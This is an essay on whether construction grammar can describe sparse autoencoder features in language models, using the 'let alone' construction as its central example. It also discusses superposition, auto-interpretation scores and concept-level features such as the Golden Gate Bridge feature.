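# Can construction grammar describe the features inside language models?

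## Background: sparse features and constructions

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories in which the basic unit of language is the construction, a learned pairing of a form with a meaning. Words, word endings, idioms, and sentence patterns that leave most of their positions open all count as constructions. Linguists began to develop the approach in the 1980s, largely because neither the dictionary nor the general rules of grammar accounted for idioms and other odd expressions.

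Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, including language models, produce their outputs. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, splits a language model's internal state into thousands or millions of features. Most of the labels researchers give these features name a word or a concept. But language models learn from text, which is full of patterns that are neither single words nor concepts, so some features may correspond to constructions instead.

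### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers. One can picture this list as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and interpretability researchers mostly work with directions in that space.

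In parts of the network, the model applies a nonlinear function to each number in the list separately, and each position in such a list is a neuron. Some neurons seem to stand for one thing, such as French text or dates, and a model would be fairly easy to read if they all did. But many are polysemantic, meaning they become active for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

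Suppose a model marks French text by adding a certain direction to the activation. If that direction has components along many neurons, all of them shift a little whenever the text is French. If the direction for dates has components along the same neurons, they shift for dates too. This example doesn't explain why the directions are spread across many neurons.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. The slight overlap causes little interference as long as each feature is inactive on most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely active together.

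Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a very small network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Large models have far more room for this. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

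Polysemantic neurons alone do not show that large language models use superposition. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, neurons would also be polysemantic if features were represented by perpendicular directions that were not aligned with individual neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, the useful directions in a model outnumber its dimensions, and nobody knows in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of candidate directions from a large sample of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply the method to language models. In the notation of later work such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE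 takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $f$ is the sparse code, a list much longer than $x$ in which most entries are zero. The second line is the decoder, which approximates the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, the columns of $W_{dec}$. These directions make up the dictionary. A feature is one dictionary entry, consisting of the direction $d_i$ and the encoder's rule for when and how strongly that entry is active.

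Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to the total activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of the dictionary directions, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. *Position* (2025) describes a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest coefficients.

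A case with two dimensions and three directions is small enough to work by hand. Space the directions 120 degrees apart, rounding to two decimals:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

In this example, $d_1$ stands for city names, $d_2$ for dates and $d_3$ for computer code. Both constants are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions, so each coefficient is the dot product of $x$ with its direction, or zero if that product is negative.

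Suppose first that the token is part of a date, with strength 2. The activation is $x = 2d_2 = (-1,\ 1.73)$. Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so the code is $(0, 2, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2d_2$, which equals $x$. Both numbers in the activation are nonzero, but only one entry in the code is. The first number would also be nonzero for a city name or computer code, so it is a simple example of a polysemantic neuron.

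The penalty matters even in this easy case. The three directions add up to zero, so adding 1 to every coefficient gives a second code, $(1, 3, 1)$, that rebuilds the same activation. Both codes have the same reconstruction error, but the second term of the loss is $2\lambda$ for the first code and $5\lambda$ for the second. The total loss is therefore lower for the first code, which describes the token as a date and nothing else.

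Suppose a city name and a date occur together, with strengths 2 and 1. The activation is $x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\ 0.87)$, and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is $(1.5, 0, 0)$. The city is too weak, the date is missing, and the reconstruction $(1.5,\ 0)$ has a squared error of 0.75. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.9, compared with 0.2 in the first case. The code $(2, 1, 0)$ would reconstruct the activation exactly, but one multiplication followed by a ReLU does not find it. This is the interference that comes with superposition, and it is severe here because the three directions overlap so much. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, they can overlap much less.

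The SAE dictionaries used in practice are large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions one with 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4. The training loss covers only reconstruction and sparsity, not words, concepts or grammar, so whoever inspects a feature afterwards has to supply its meaning.

### The two sides of a feature

We can look for that meaning on a feature's input side, which is the text that activates it, and on its output side, which is how its activity affects what the model does next.

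Cunningham and colleagues studied a feature in a Pythia model that activated mostly on apostrophes and weakly on some other punctuation. In a causal intervention, they removed the feature and measured how the model's output changed. The prediction that fell most was the token "s". So the feature detects an apostrophe and makes the model more likely to predict the "s" that follows in possessives and in contractions such as "let's". It did not cover every apostrophe. One of its neighbours in the dictionary was active in contexts like "they'll" and another in contexts like "don't".

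"Apostrophe" would be a correct label for the input side of all three features, and it would miss what separates them.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing both what activates a feature and how it affects the model's behaviour, where possible. In practice, labels tend to describe the input, because most come from auto-interpretation, in which a language model reads text that activates the feature and then writes the label. Such a label can fit the text very well without describing the feature's effect on behaviour, since, as Shi and colleagues note, a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

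### What a construction is

The linguist Adele Goldberg has done much to shape the current version of construction grammar. In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, she describes constructions as pairings of form and function at every level, from parts of words to abstract sentence patterns. Function here includes ordinary meaning, what a speaker treats as old or new information, the level of formality, and the speaker's attitude. The examples below range from fixed to open.

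| Construction | Fixed part | Open positions | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| *saunter* (a word) | all of it | none | to walk in a relaxed way |
| *happily ever after* (an idiom) | all of it | none | the ending of a fairy tale |
| *V-ing* (a suffix) | *-ing* | a verb | an action in progress, among others |
| *the X-er, the Y-er* | *the*, *the*, and two comparatives | what is compared, and the clause that follows each comparative | one quantity varies with another |
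| double-object pattern (*She baked him something*) | no particular word | subject, verb, two objects | someone transfers a thing to someone, or means to |

A slot is an open position in a construction, and its filler is whatever occupies it in a given sentence. In "The bigger they come, the harder they fall", *bigger* and *harder* are fillers. A construction is schematic to the extent that its positions are open rather than fixed by particular words. "It takes one to know one" allows no changes. In "blow one's nose", the tense of the verb and the possessor can change, but little else can.

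Speakers also fill a slot with some words more often than others. Goldberg reports that in a corpus of about a billion words of American English, *a guess* follows the verb *hazard* roughly half the time. When she asked 20 English speakers to continue a sentence that broke off after *hazard*, about half of them supplied *a guess*. People also hazard wild guesses, educated guesses and occasionally a percentage.

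It is harder to see that the double-object pattern has a meaning than that a word or an idiom does, because the pattern contains no fixed words. Goldberg's evidence is the verb *bake*. Baking involves no transfer, but "She baked him something" implies that she meant him to have it, so that part of the meaning must come from the pattern. She explains this by frequency. *Give* is the main verb in about half of all uses of the pattern, so speakers come to associate the meaning of *give* with the pattern itself, even when it is used with another verb.

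For this reason Goldberg now defines a construction as a cluster of imperfect memories of utterances, grouped by shared aspects of form, function and context. She no longer treats it as a rule that exists apart from its uses. Such a cluster can have typical and doubtful members.

*Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions* (Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor, 1988) offers an older and more practical test. An expression is evidence of a construction, a pattern speakers have to learn, if its properties don't follow entirely from its words and independently known grammatical rules, and if it can't simply be listed as a fixed phrase. "Him, be a doctor?" passes the test. The rules of English don't predict the subject *him* with a bare verb, or that the sentence expresses disbelief, and no list could hold every sentence of this type because speakers can always form new ones, such as "Her,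 write a novel?"

Linguists call the structured inventory of a language's constructions its constructicon (Goldberg prefers "ConstructionNet"). It links general constructions to more specific ones. For example, "The bigger they come, the harder they fall" is a fixed expression and also an instance of *the X-er, the Y-er*. A reviewer suggested to Fillmore and colleagues that *the X-er, the Y-er* is itself an instance of a looser pattern of two parallel phrases, as in "Garbage in, garbage out" and "Cold hands, warm heart". They agreed that the patterns were similar but argued that a learner must still acquire the specific one, because nobody who knew only the general pattern could work out how to form *the X-er, the Y-er* sentences.

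In many other theories of grammar, especially in the generative tradition that Noam Chomsky founded, constructions are not basic units. These theories assume a lexicon and a small set of general rules for combining and interpreting words, and treat what traditional grammars call "the passive" or "the negative question" as a by-product of those rules.

### The example of "X, let alone Y"

The paper by Fillmore and colleagues is mostly about one expression, and linguists have returned to it ever since:

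> I doubt he made colonel in World War II, let alone general.

The sentence has four parts. The phrases *colonel* (X) and *general* (Y) contrast with each other. Both share the words *he made … in World War II*, and *I doubt* adds a negative meaning to the whole. A hearer reconstructs two statements from these parts, that he probably did not make colonel and that he probably did not make general.

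In form, *let alone* behaves in many ways like *and* or *or*. It joins phrases of the same type, whether nouns ("shrimp, let alone squid") or verbs ("touch the shrimp, let alone clean the squid"). It can even join sequences that are not phrases, as in "They couldn't make John eat the shrimp, let alone Lucille the squid". But it can't replace *and* in several constructions. "It's shrimp and squid that Max won't eat" becomes ungrammatical when *let alone* replaces *and*. *Let alone* also can't ordinarily join two complete clauses, so "I couldn't afford the red ones, let alone I couldn't afford the black ones" is ungrammatical.

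The second restriction is that *let alone* normally needs a negative such as *not*, or something similar such as *doubt*, *barely*, *too tired to* or *fail to*. Much the same contexts allow the word *any*, and linguists call expressions restricted in this way negative polarity items. The restriction does not follow from meaning in any simple way. Someone who almost reached Denver did not reach Denver, yet "He almost reached Denver, let alone Chicago" is bad, while "He barely reached Denver, let alone Chicago" is fine. Fillmore and colleagues also discuss exceptions that people really said, such as "You've got enough material there for a whole semester, let alone a week". They guessed that the speaker of such a sentence is denying something, here another person's worry about not filling a week, and that for some speakers this denial is negative enough to allow *let alone*.

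The meaning of the construction depends on a scale. Someone who says "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid" assumes an ordering in which squid is harder to get people to eat than shrimp. Fillmore and colleagues define the required structure exactly and call it a scalar model. Their example has four professors in descending order of learning (Apotheosis, Brilliant, Competent and Dimm) and four languages in ascending order of difficulty (English, French, Greek and Hittite). Anyone who can read one of the languages can also read the easier ones, and each professor can read every language that the less learned professors can. Pairing each professor with each language gives sixteen statements, such as "Brilliant can read Greek".

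Call one pair $q$ lower than another pair $p$ if $q$ is no further along either list than $p$ and is less far along at least one. Write $P(p)$ for the statement about pair $p$. The statements form a scalar model if, for any two different pairs,

$$P(p) \text{ entails } P(q) \quad \text{exactly when } q \text{ is lower than } p.$$

Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so $\neg P(q)$ entails $\neg P(p)$. For example, if Brilliant can read Greek, he can read French. So if he cannot read French, he cannot read Greek, and neither can Dimm.

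A *let alone* sentence has to meet three conditions. Its two statements must belong to the same scalar model, they must be both positive or both negative, and the first must be stronger, meaning that it entails the second but not the other way round. "Brilliant can't read French, let alone Greek" meets all three, but it would fail the last if the two languages were swapped.

"Let alone" requires a scale as well as an entailment. "Fred doesn't have an odd number of books, let alone seventy-five" sounds wrong, although not having an odd number of books entails not having seventy-five. Fillmore and colleagues make the comparison acceptable by imagining a lottery in which every odd-numbered ticket wins a small prize and ticket 75 wins the big one. We can then say of a disappointed friend, "He didn't even have an odd number, let alone seventy-five". The entailment is the same, but the lottery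 adds a scale of prizes.

The words themselves often do not determine which scale applies. A hearer infers from "She didn't get to Berlin, let alone Warsaw" that she was travelling east, or west if the cities are swapped. Neither the city names nor the negation conveys this direction. The *let alone* construction requires the hearer to find an ordering and fixes which way it runs.

Descriptions of *let alone* often use a shorter formula. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), for instance, puts the second phrase higher on the scale than the first. That works for sentences with an ordinary negation, where the second phrase, a general, outranks the first, a colonel. But in the sentence about teaching material, the second phrase, a week, is the lower one. In both cases, the stronger statement comes first.

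Speakers use this arrangement to answer a question and volunteer something more informative. Someone asked whether they would pay ten dollars for a thing could just say "no", but "I wouldn't pay five dollars for it, let alone ten" adds that even five is too much, which makes the refusal of ten more emphatic. A later paper, *An afterthought on let alone*, adds a second use, in which the first statement is the one that matters in context and the speaker tacks on the second as an afterthought.

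*Let alone* has close relatives in *much less*, *never mind* and *not to mention*, and all of them are rare. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues found fewer than 300 cases of *let alone* in a training corpus of about 100 million words. Some of these strings signal the construction more reliably than others. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, checked 100 corpus examples of each string. All 100 examples of "let alone" were the construction, but only 44 of "much less" were, because people also write things like "it costs much less".

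### What should a label name?

Those 56 other cases of "much less" illustrate the problem of labelling features. Suppose a feature is active on these two words in "He can't walk, much less run". A researcher who labelled it with the words "much less" would expect it to be active in "it costs much less" as well. With a concept such as "comparison" as the label, the researcher would also expect it to be active on "cheaper than" and "twice as big". If the label is the construction, the feature should be inactive in the sentence about cost and might well be active on "let alone". It should also make the model more likely to continue in ways that fit the scale.

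The three labels fit the first sentence equally well but differ on nearly everything else. Should a feature's label then name a word, a concept, a construction, or a kind of category that linguistics has no term for yet?

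## The case for describing features as constructions

The argument for describing features as constructions is that language models learn by predicting text, and recognizing constructions helps them do it. For example, a model can best predict what follows "She didn't get to Berlin, let alone" by using the whole pattern, not just the last words. Some of the features that add up to the model's activations should therefore correspond to such patterns. The researchers who have come closest to making this argument were writing about whole models, not features.

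### From models to features

The computational linguist Leonie Weissweiler and her colleagues argue in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) that a language model can't fully do its job without learning constructions. Their reason is that constructions are a property of the text a model has to predict, so they don't need to assume that models work as people do. One of their examples is "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino". As with *bake* in "She baked him something", part of the meaning comes from the pattern, which here tells the reader that the sneeze removed the foam. The translation program DeepL lost that part of the meaning in German, Italian and Turkish.

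The same paper raises the difficulty that, if nearly any word can fill a slot, a model can't store the pattern's meaning with the words that fill it. The meaning would have to be stored in the model's weights, which are hard to inspect, and Weissweiler and her colleagues think it's possible that the weights can't store such meanings at all. SAEs could help here. If some layers respond to a construction, their response has to affect the activations, because later layers receive nothing else. An SAE trained on those activations might have a single entry for the construction, or it might represent the construction with several entries.

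Goldberg lists six parallels between large language models and her "usage-based" approach, which holds that people learn a language from the utterances they encounter. The two most relevant to features are prediction and compression. A model trained to predict the next word has the information it needs to learn slots. Its uncertainty rises at an open slot, where many different words could come next, and the spread of likely words shows what the slot accepts. A model also has to compress its training text, so related constructions end up sharing part of their representation.

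Goldberg's analysis of one sentence is even closer to what an SAE does. She breaks down a sentence that begins "Wasn't it actually Everett who consistently demonstrated remarkable linguistic skills" into the constructions it combines. These include a yes/no question with a contracted negative, the "it was X who" pattern, a relative clause, several noun phrases, a few word endings and all the individual words. An SAE likewise describes an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

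*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) proposes that mastering a language takes hundreds of thousands of constructions, which is within the range of SAE dictionary sizes. This match is weak evidence for describing features as constructions, since researchers choose the size of the dictionary before they train it.

None of these three papers discusses SAE features. Goldberg tested GPT-4 by asking it what unusual sentences meant, and Weissweiler's doctoral thesis, *Computational Approaches to Construction Grammar and Morphology* (2025), treats probes and behavioural tests as the ways to interpret a model. Extending claims about models to their features needs a separate argument, because a model could handle *let alone* perfectly without having any single feature for it. Goldberg might not welcome this extension, since she doubts that any fixed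 set of descriptive symbols can capture what a language expresses, and a list of labelled features is such a set.

### What word and concept labels leave out

Suppose a feature is active on "let alone" in Scivetti and colleagues' sentence "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". The simplest label, "let alone", would describe the feature's inputs well, since these words nearly always signal the construction. But it would leave out the negative earlier in the sentence, the contrast between the two rocks, and the implication that the huge rock is harder to lift, so it would give no idea of what the feature does.

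A word label also fails on the input side for *much less*. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that only about 100 of the phrase's 765 uses in a small model's training data were instances of the construction.

A concept label such as "difference in difficulty" has the opposite weakness, since it captures the scale but not the way the sentence expresses it. Given that label, we would also expect the feature to be active on "Huge rocks are harder to lift than tiny ones". The label also leaves out the fact that the phrase after "let alone" is usually of the same type as the one it contrasts with. That pattern helps predict the next word, so a feature may well represent it.

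Scivetti and colleagues also use a version with *or*: "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one." The rocks, their sizes and the failure to lift them remain, but the sentence no longer implies that one is harder to lift than the other. That implication came from *let alone*, and neither the general concept nor the individual words would explain why it disappeared.

A researcher could write a longer label, such as "the words *let alone*, joining two phrases that contrast on a scale". This label would be accurate, and it would pair a form with a meaning, so it would describe a construction even if the researcher didn't call it one.

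### Matching the parts

The proposal pairs five aspects of constructions with five aspects of features.

| Construction | Feature | Prediction for *let alone* |
|---|---|---|
| form | input side | active when the words join two contrasting phrases |
| meaning or function | output side | leads the model to treat the first statement as the stronger one |
| slots | context that varies between activating sentences | active with *shrimp* and *squid* as well as *colonel* and *general* |
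| graded membership | strength of activation | weaker in doubtful cases, such as "a whole semester, let alone a week" |
| links in the constructicon | families of general and specific features | shares a more general feature with *never mind* |

A construction's form can be matched to the text on which a feature is active, but this match can be trivial, because every feature is active on some text and all text has some form. The match is informative only if the feature is inactive on text that contains the same words but falls outside the construction, whose limits linguists establish from corpora. Most current models also process text from left to right. At the word "alone" in the "let alone" construction, such a model has processed the negative and the first phrase but not the second, so no feature at that point can depend on the complete construction. A feature for the whole construction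 would have to become active later, perhaps at the end of the sentence.

A feature's effect on later text is evidence of a construction's function, but not the function itself. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that features get their meaning from the causal chains that connect the prompt to the generated text, which would make form the start of a chain and function its end.

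To test the match, researchers would have to intervene on the feature. They could add it while a model processes the version with *or*, then check whether the model treats the huge rock as harder to lift. But a model can learn that huge rocks are harder to lift without learning the construction. A better test uses the reversed sentence, "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which absurdly implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift. If removing the feature weakens that implication, the feature carries some of the construction's meaning. If removing it only makes a noun phrase less likely to come next, the feature may carry just the form.

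The second outcome is quite possible. Weissweiler and her colleagues point out that a model can often predict a word in a construction without representing what the construction means, so training may do little to produce that representation. Few studies could detect the difference, because few intervene on the model. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed research on syntax in language models and found that only 19% of studies used interventions.

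**Slots and variable context.** A feature that is active with many different words doesn't necessarily represent a slot, since it may simply ignore those words. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, provide a way to state what a slot feature would need. They model an activation, up to a linear transformation, as a sum over the positions in a sentence:

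$$h = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

Here $r_i$ is a vector for a position, such as subject or object, and $f_i$ is a vector for the word that fills it. For each position $j$ there is a vector $u_j$ that picks out that position, because its dot product with $r_j$ is 1 and its dot product with every other position vector is 0. Multiplying $h$ by $u_j$ therefore leaves only $f_j$. A feature that compares the result with some vector $g$ computes

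$$g^{\top} h\, u_j = g \cdot f_j$$

The choice of $g$ determines what kind of feature this is. Zhang and McCoy set $g$ to the vector of a single word, which gives a feature for one word in one position, such as *actor* as the subject. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, so a full set has 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features. The SAEs they built this way captured an average of 96% of the variation in the activations.

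But a feature for *actor* as the subject represents a filler in a slot rather than the slot itself. For a slot feature, $g \cdot f_j$ would have to be high for every word the slot accepts and low for other words, so the accepted words must share a component that the others lack. In the verb slot of the double-object pattern, *tell* and *bake* should have more of this component than *proclaim*, since "She proclaimed them something" sounds odd. Zhang and McCoy note that a separate concept for every word in every position would require an impractically large number of concepts, which is a reason to expect something more economical in real language than their 159 features. Whether SAEs learn slot features is a separate empirical question.

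**Graded membership and activation strength.** Goldberg's constructions have typical and less typical members, and features activate to different degrees, so activation strength could correspond to degree of membership. *Position* defines an interpretable feature more strictly, by the presence or absence of a single concept. Activation strength would represent degree of membership only if it tracked an independent measure of how typical a sentence is, such as speakers' judgements.

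The *way* construction would be a good test. According to Goldberg, *make* is the verb in roughly 40% of its uses, so "She made her way into the room" is typical and "He charmed his way into the meeting" is less so. A feature for the construction should activate more strongly on the first. That result alone wouldn't show that the feature represents the construction, because it might just respond to the verb *make* or to a common string of words. Overlap between directions can also weaken a feature's activation when another feature is active, however typical the sentence is.

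Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of features that tend to be active together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, especially when the SAE was small. But being active together is not enough to establish a link in the constructicon, since features for *salt* and *pepper* might also be active together. If one feature corresponds to a general construction and another to a more specific version of it, the general feature should be active wherever the specific one is, but not vice versa, and the two should share some effect.

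There is evidence of shared structure in models, though not yet in SAE dictionaries. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-6.9B with seven constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, as *what* does in "What did she eat?". Researchers took the model's representation of one construction and inserted it into another. Representations from frequent constructions, such as questions, worked in rarer ones, which suggests that the model handles them partly in the same way. The researchers trained directions for this experiment rather than using SAE features.

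An SAE could also hide a link that exists in the model. Suppose a general feature for contrast and a specific one for *let alone* have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. Using a separate entry for each adds 2 to the sum of coefficients that training penalises. A single entry halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activation with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, so training will tend to favour the merged entry if the dictionary has room for it. The general entry would then be inactive in sentences with *let alone*, and the link would be missing from the dictionary even though the model used both directions.

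### No direct test so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to label the entries of an SAE dictionary with constructions. The closest is *LinguaLens* (2025), which compares sentences with and without a linguistic property, looks for SAE features that respond to the difference, and then alters those features to see how the output changes. Its properties include relative clauses, tag questions and subject-auxiliary inversion (as in "Does it matter?"), all of which Goldberg counts as constructions. But *LinguaLens* sorts its properties into morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics, whereas a construction label would connect a form, such as a tag question, with what speakers use it for.

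Other work on SAE features uses smaller or more general categories than constructions. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) looks for features that predict word classes such as noun and verb in Llama-3-8B, and leaves relations between words to future work. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) looks for grammatical concepts that several languages share. Researchers who start from constructions have used tools other than SAEs. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), for example, studies patterns that express who did what to whom, partly through the attention that BERT, an older language model, gives to different words.

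The proposal combines ideas from two literatures, and nobody has tested it directly. Evidence that models learn constructions makes the proposal more plausible but doesn't show that individual features correspond to constructions.

### Is it only an analogy?

A sceptic could say that the match between features and constructions is only an analogy, because a construction belongs to people who use a language and a feature is a direction in a model's activations. This objection is hard to disprove without direct tests.

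But other labels depend on the same kind of comparison. The label "French text" is useful if it predicts when a feature is active and what the feature does, and a researcher can use it without claiming that the French language is a direction in a model. Researchers can make the same modest claim with a construction label, and the claim can be wrong. If "the *let alone* construction" predicts no more about a feature than the words "let alone" do, researchers should drop the longer label.

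Saying that the model itself works with constructions as units is a stronger claim. Good predictions about inputs and outputs wouldn't be enough to show this, because a model could produce the same behaviour from many smaller pieces. The evidence would also have to cover slots, strengths and links. One can reasonably accept construction labels as descriptions while remaining unsure whether the model works with constructions as units.

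### Is the unit too broad?

The breadth of the term is a more awkward problem. If words, suffixes and sentence patterns are all constructions, then a feature for the word *saunter* is a construction feature, and almost any result would confirm that features are constructions. Goldberg defends the single term by arguing that these units have much in common, since all of them can have fixed or open parts and tend to have a range of related meanings. That may justify a single theory of language, but it doesn't make "construction" an informative label for a feature.

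The labels would have to name particular constructions, which can be quite informative even when most of their slots are open. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg discuss *X is the new Y*, as in "Orange is the new black". "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" makes sense because chips now hold the place in the economy that oil once did. "Orange is the new oil" is odd, although its grammar is the same. A feature that represented the construction, including the limits on its slots, should distinguish these two sentences about oil. A label that listed only word classes would give no reason to expect this.

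Some features would also not be constructions. Goldberg expects constructions to vary between languages, so a concept would better describe a feature that was active on plurals in many languages, whatever their form. A feature that responded to a form but had no consistent effect wouldn't be a construction either. A word label describes features for single words just as well, so evidence for the proposal has to come from features for patterns that are at least partly open.

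Whoever labels a feature as a construction still has to choose how general the label should be. "She gave her a call" is an instance of both *give someone a call* and the broader double-object pattern. If a feature is active on this sentence, it should also be active on "She baked him something" if the broader label is right, but not if the narrower one is.

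## The case for words, concepts and standard linguistic categories

Researchers only have to choose between *give someone a call* and the double-object pattern if they want to describe features as constructions. Most instead describe a feature with whatever seems to fit the text that activates it, usually a word, a concept or a category from a grammar textbook. The simplest position in this debate is that they should keep doing so.

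"Concept" is about as broad a term as "construction". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys research on concept labels, and its examples of concepts include words starting with "anti-", direct objects and the names of capital cities. The case for concept labels therefore depends on how well particular labels work.

### How researchers write and score labels

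Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out the three steps of auto-interpretation in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the pattern. At their prices, labelling a million features would cost about $200. Finally, they gave a language model the label and some new text, and asked it to predict where the feature would be active.

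One of their features was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Its label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. A scoring model given that label should pick out "We needed to go back to" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks".

There are several ways to turn such predictions into a score. Paulo and colleagues compared five of them with human ratings of 81 labels.

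| Score | What it tests | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| fuzzing | whether a model can tell if the right tokens are marked | 0.69 |
| simulation | whether a model can predict the feature's strength at each token | 0.60 |
| detection | whether a model can tell if a passage activates the feature | 0.59 |
| surprisal | whether the label makes activating text easier to predict | 0.34 |
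| embedding | whether the label and activating text have similar numerical representations | 0.32 |

All five scores test labels against a feature's inputs, while a sixth, intervention scoring, tests labels based on the feature's effects on output. Detection and fuzzing test how well a label separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, so their results depend heavily on which inactive passages are chosen. Suppose a feature is active on "much less" only when the phrase is the construction. A random sample of 100 inactive passages will rarely contain "much less", so the plain label "much less" would score as well as a label that named the construction, unless someone added passages like "it costs much less". Paulo and colleagues list the choice of inactive passages as something to improve.

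A high score for a word or concept label is good evidence that the label is useful, but only weak evidence that a construction label would be worse.

### Features with no fixed form

Concept labels work best for features whose inputs share only their meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation of all features each time. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

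The Greek and Chinese names for the bridge share no characters, and a picture of it contains no words. A pairing of one linguistic form with one meaning therefore seems the wrong unit for this feature, whereas "the Golden Gate Bridge" describes both what activates the feature and how it affects the model's output.

Another feature was active on Python, C or Scheme code in which "right" was misspelled "rihgt". It was also active on other errors in code, such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions, so it was not a general typo detector. Raising it on correct code made Claude produce a false error message, and lowering it on faulty code made Claude predict the output that correct code would have produced. The concept "error in code" covers all of this, and it is hard to see what construction could, since "rihgt" and "1 / 0" have no form in common.

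A third feature responded to functions that add numbers. It was active on the name *bar* if the program had defined *bar* as addition, even when *bar* added by calling another function, and inactive if *bar* was multiplication. A construction is a learned pairing, but Claude can't have learned in training that *bar* means addition, because the program gave the name that meaning a few lines earlier.

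These examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature because it was easy to interpret, and they trained their SAEs on the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Layers closer to the input or the output may well have more features tied to particular forms.

Even the Golden Gate Bridge label fits imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate how well the label matched roughly 1,000 activating texts, on a scale from 0 to 3. The match was close for texts that activated the feature strongly but looser for those that activated it weakly, such as texts about other San Francisco landmarks. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues worry less about the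 weak cases because strong activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

### Could these features be half a construction?

A constructionist can reply that a construction pairs a form with a meaning, and that a feature like this one represents only the meaning. The names of the bridge in English, Chinese and Greek would then be three constructions that share a meaning. Training pushes a model to compress its training text, which favors storing that meaning only once.

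The reply is reasonable, but it requires accepting that the feature itself is not a construction, which is a large concession. Other researchers already call a meaning without a fixed form a concept, so the feature's label would be "the Golden Gate Bridge" either way. A vocabulary of constructions would also need a second kind of entry for such meanings.

The reply also makes the proposal harder to refute. If a feature with only a form or only a meaning counts as half a construction, and a feature with both counts as a whole one, then nearly any feature supports the theory. To avoid this, a constructionist would have to predict how the halves connect. For instance, they might predict that the Greek and Chinese names have separate features, and that removing the Greek one weakens the shared feature on Greek text but not on Chinese text.

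### *LinguaLens* and the levels of language

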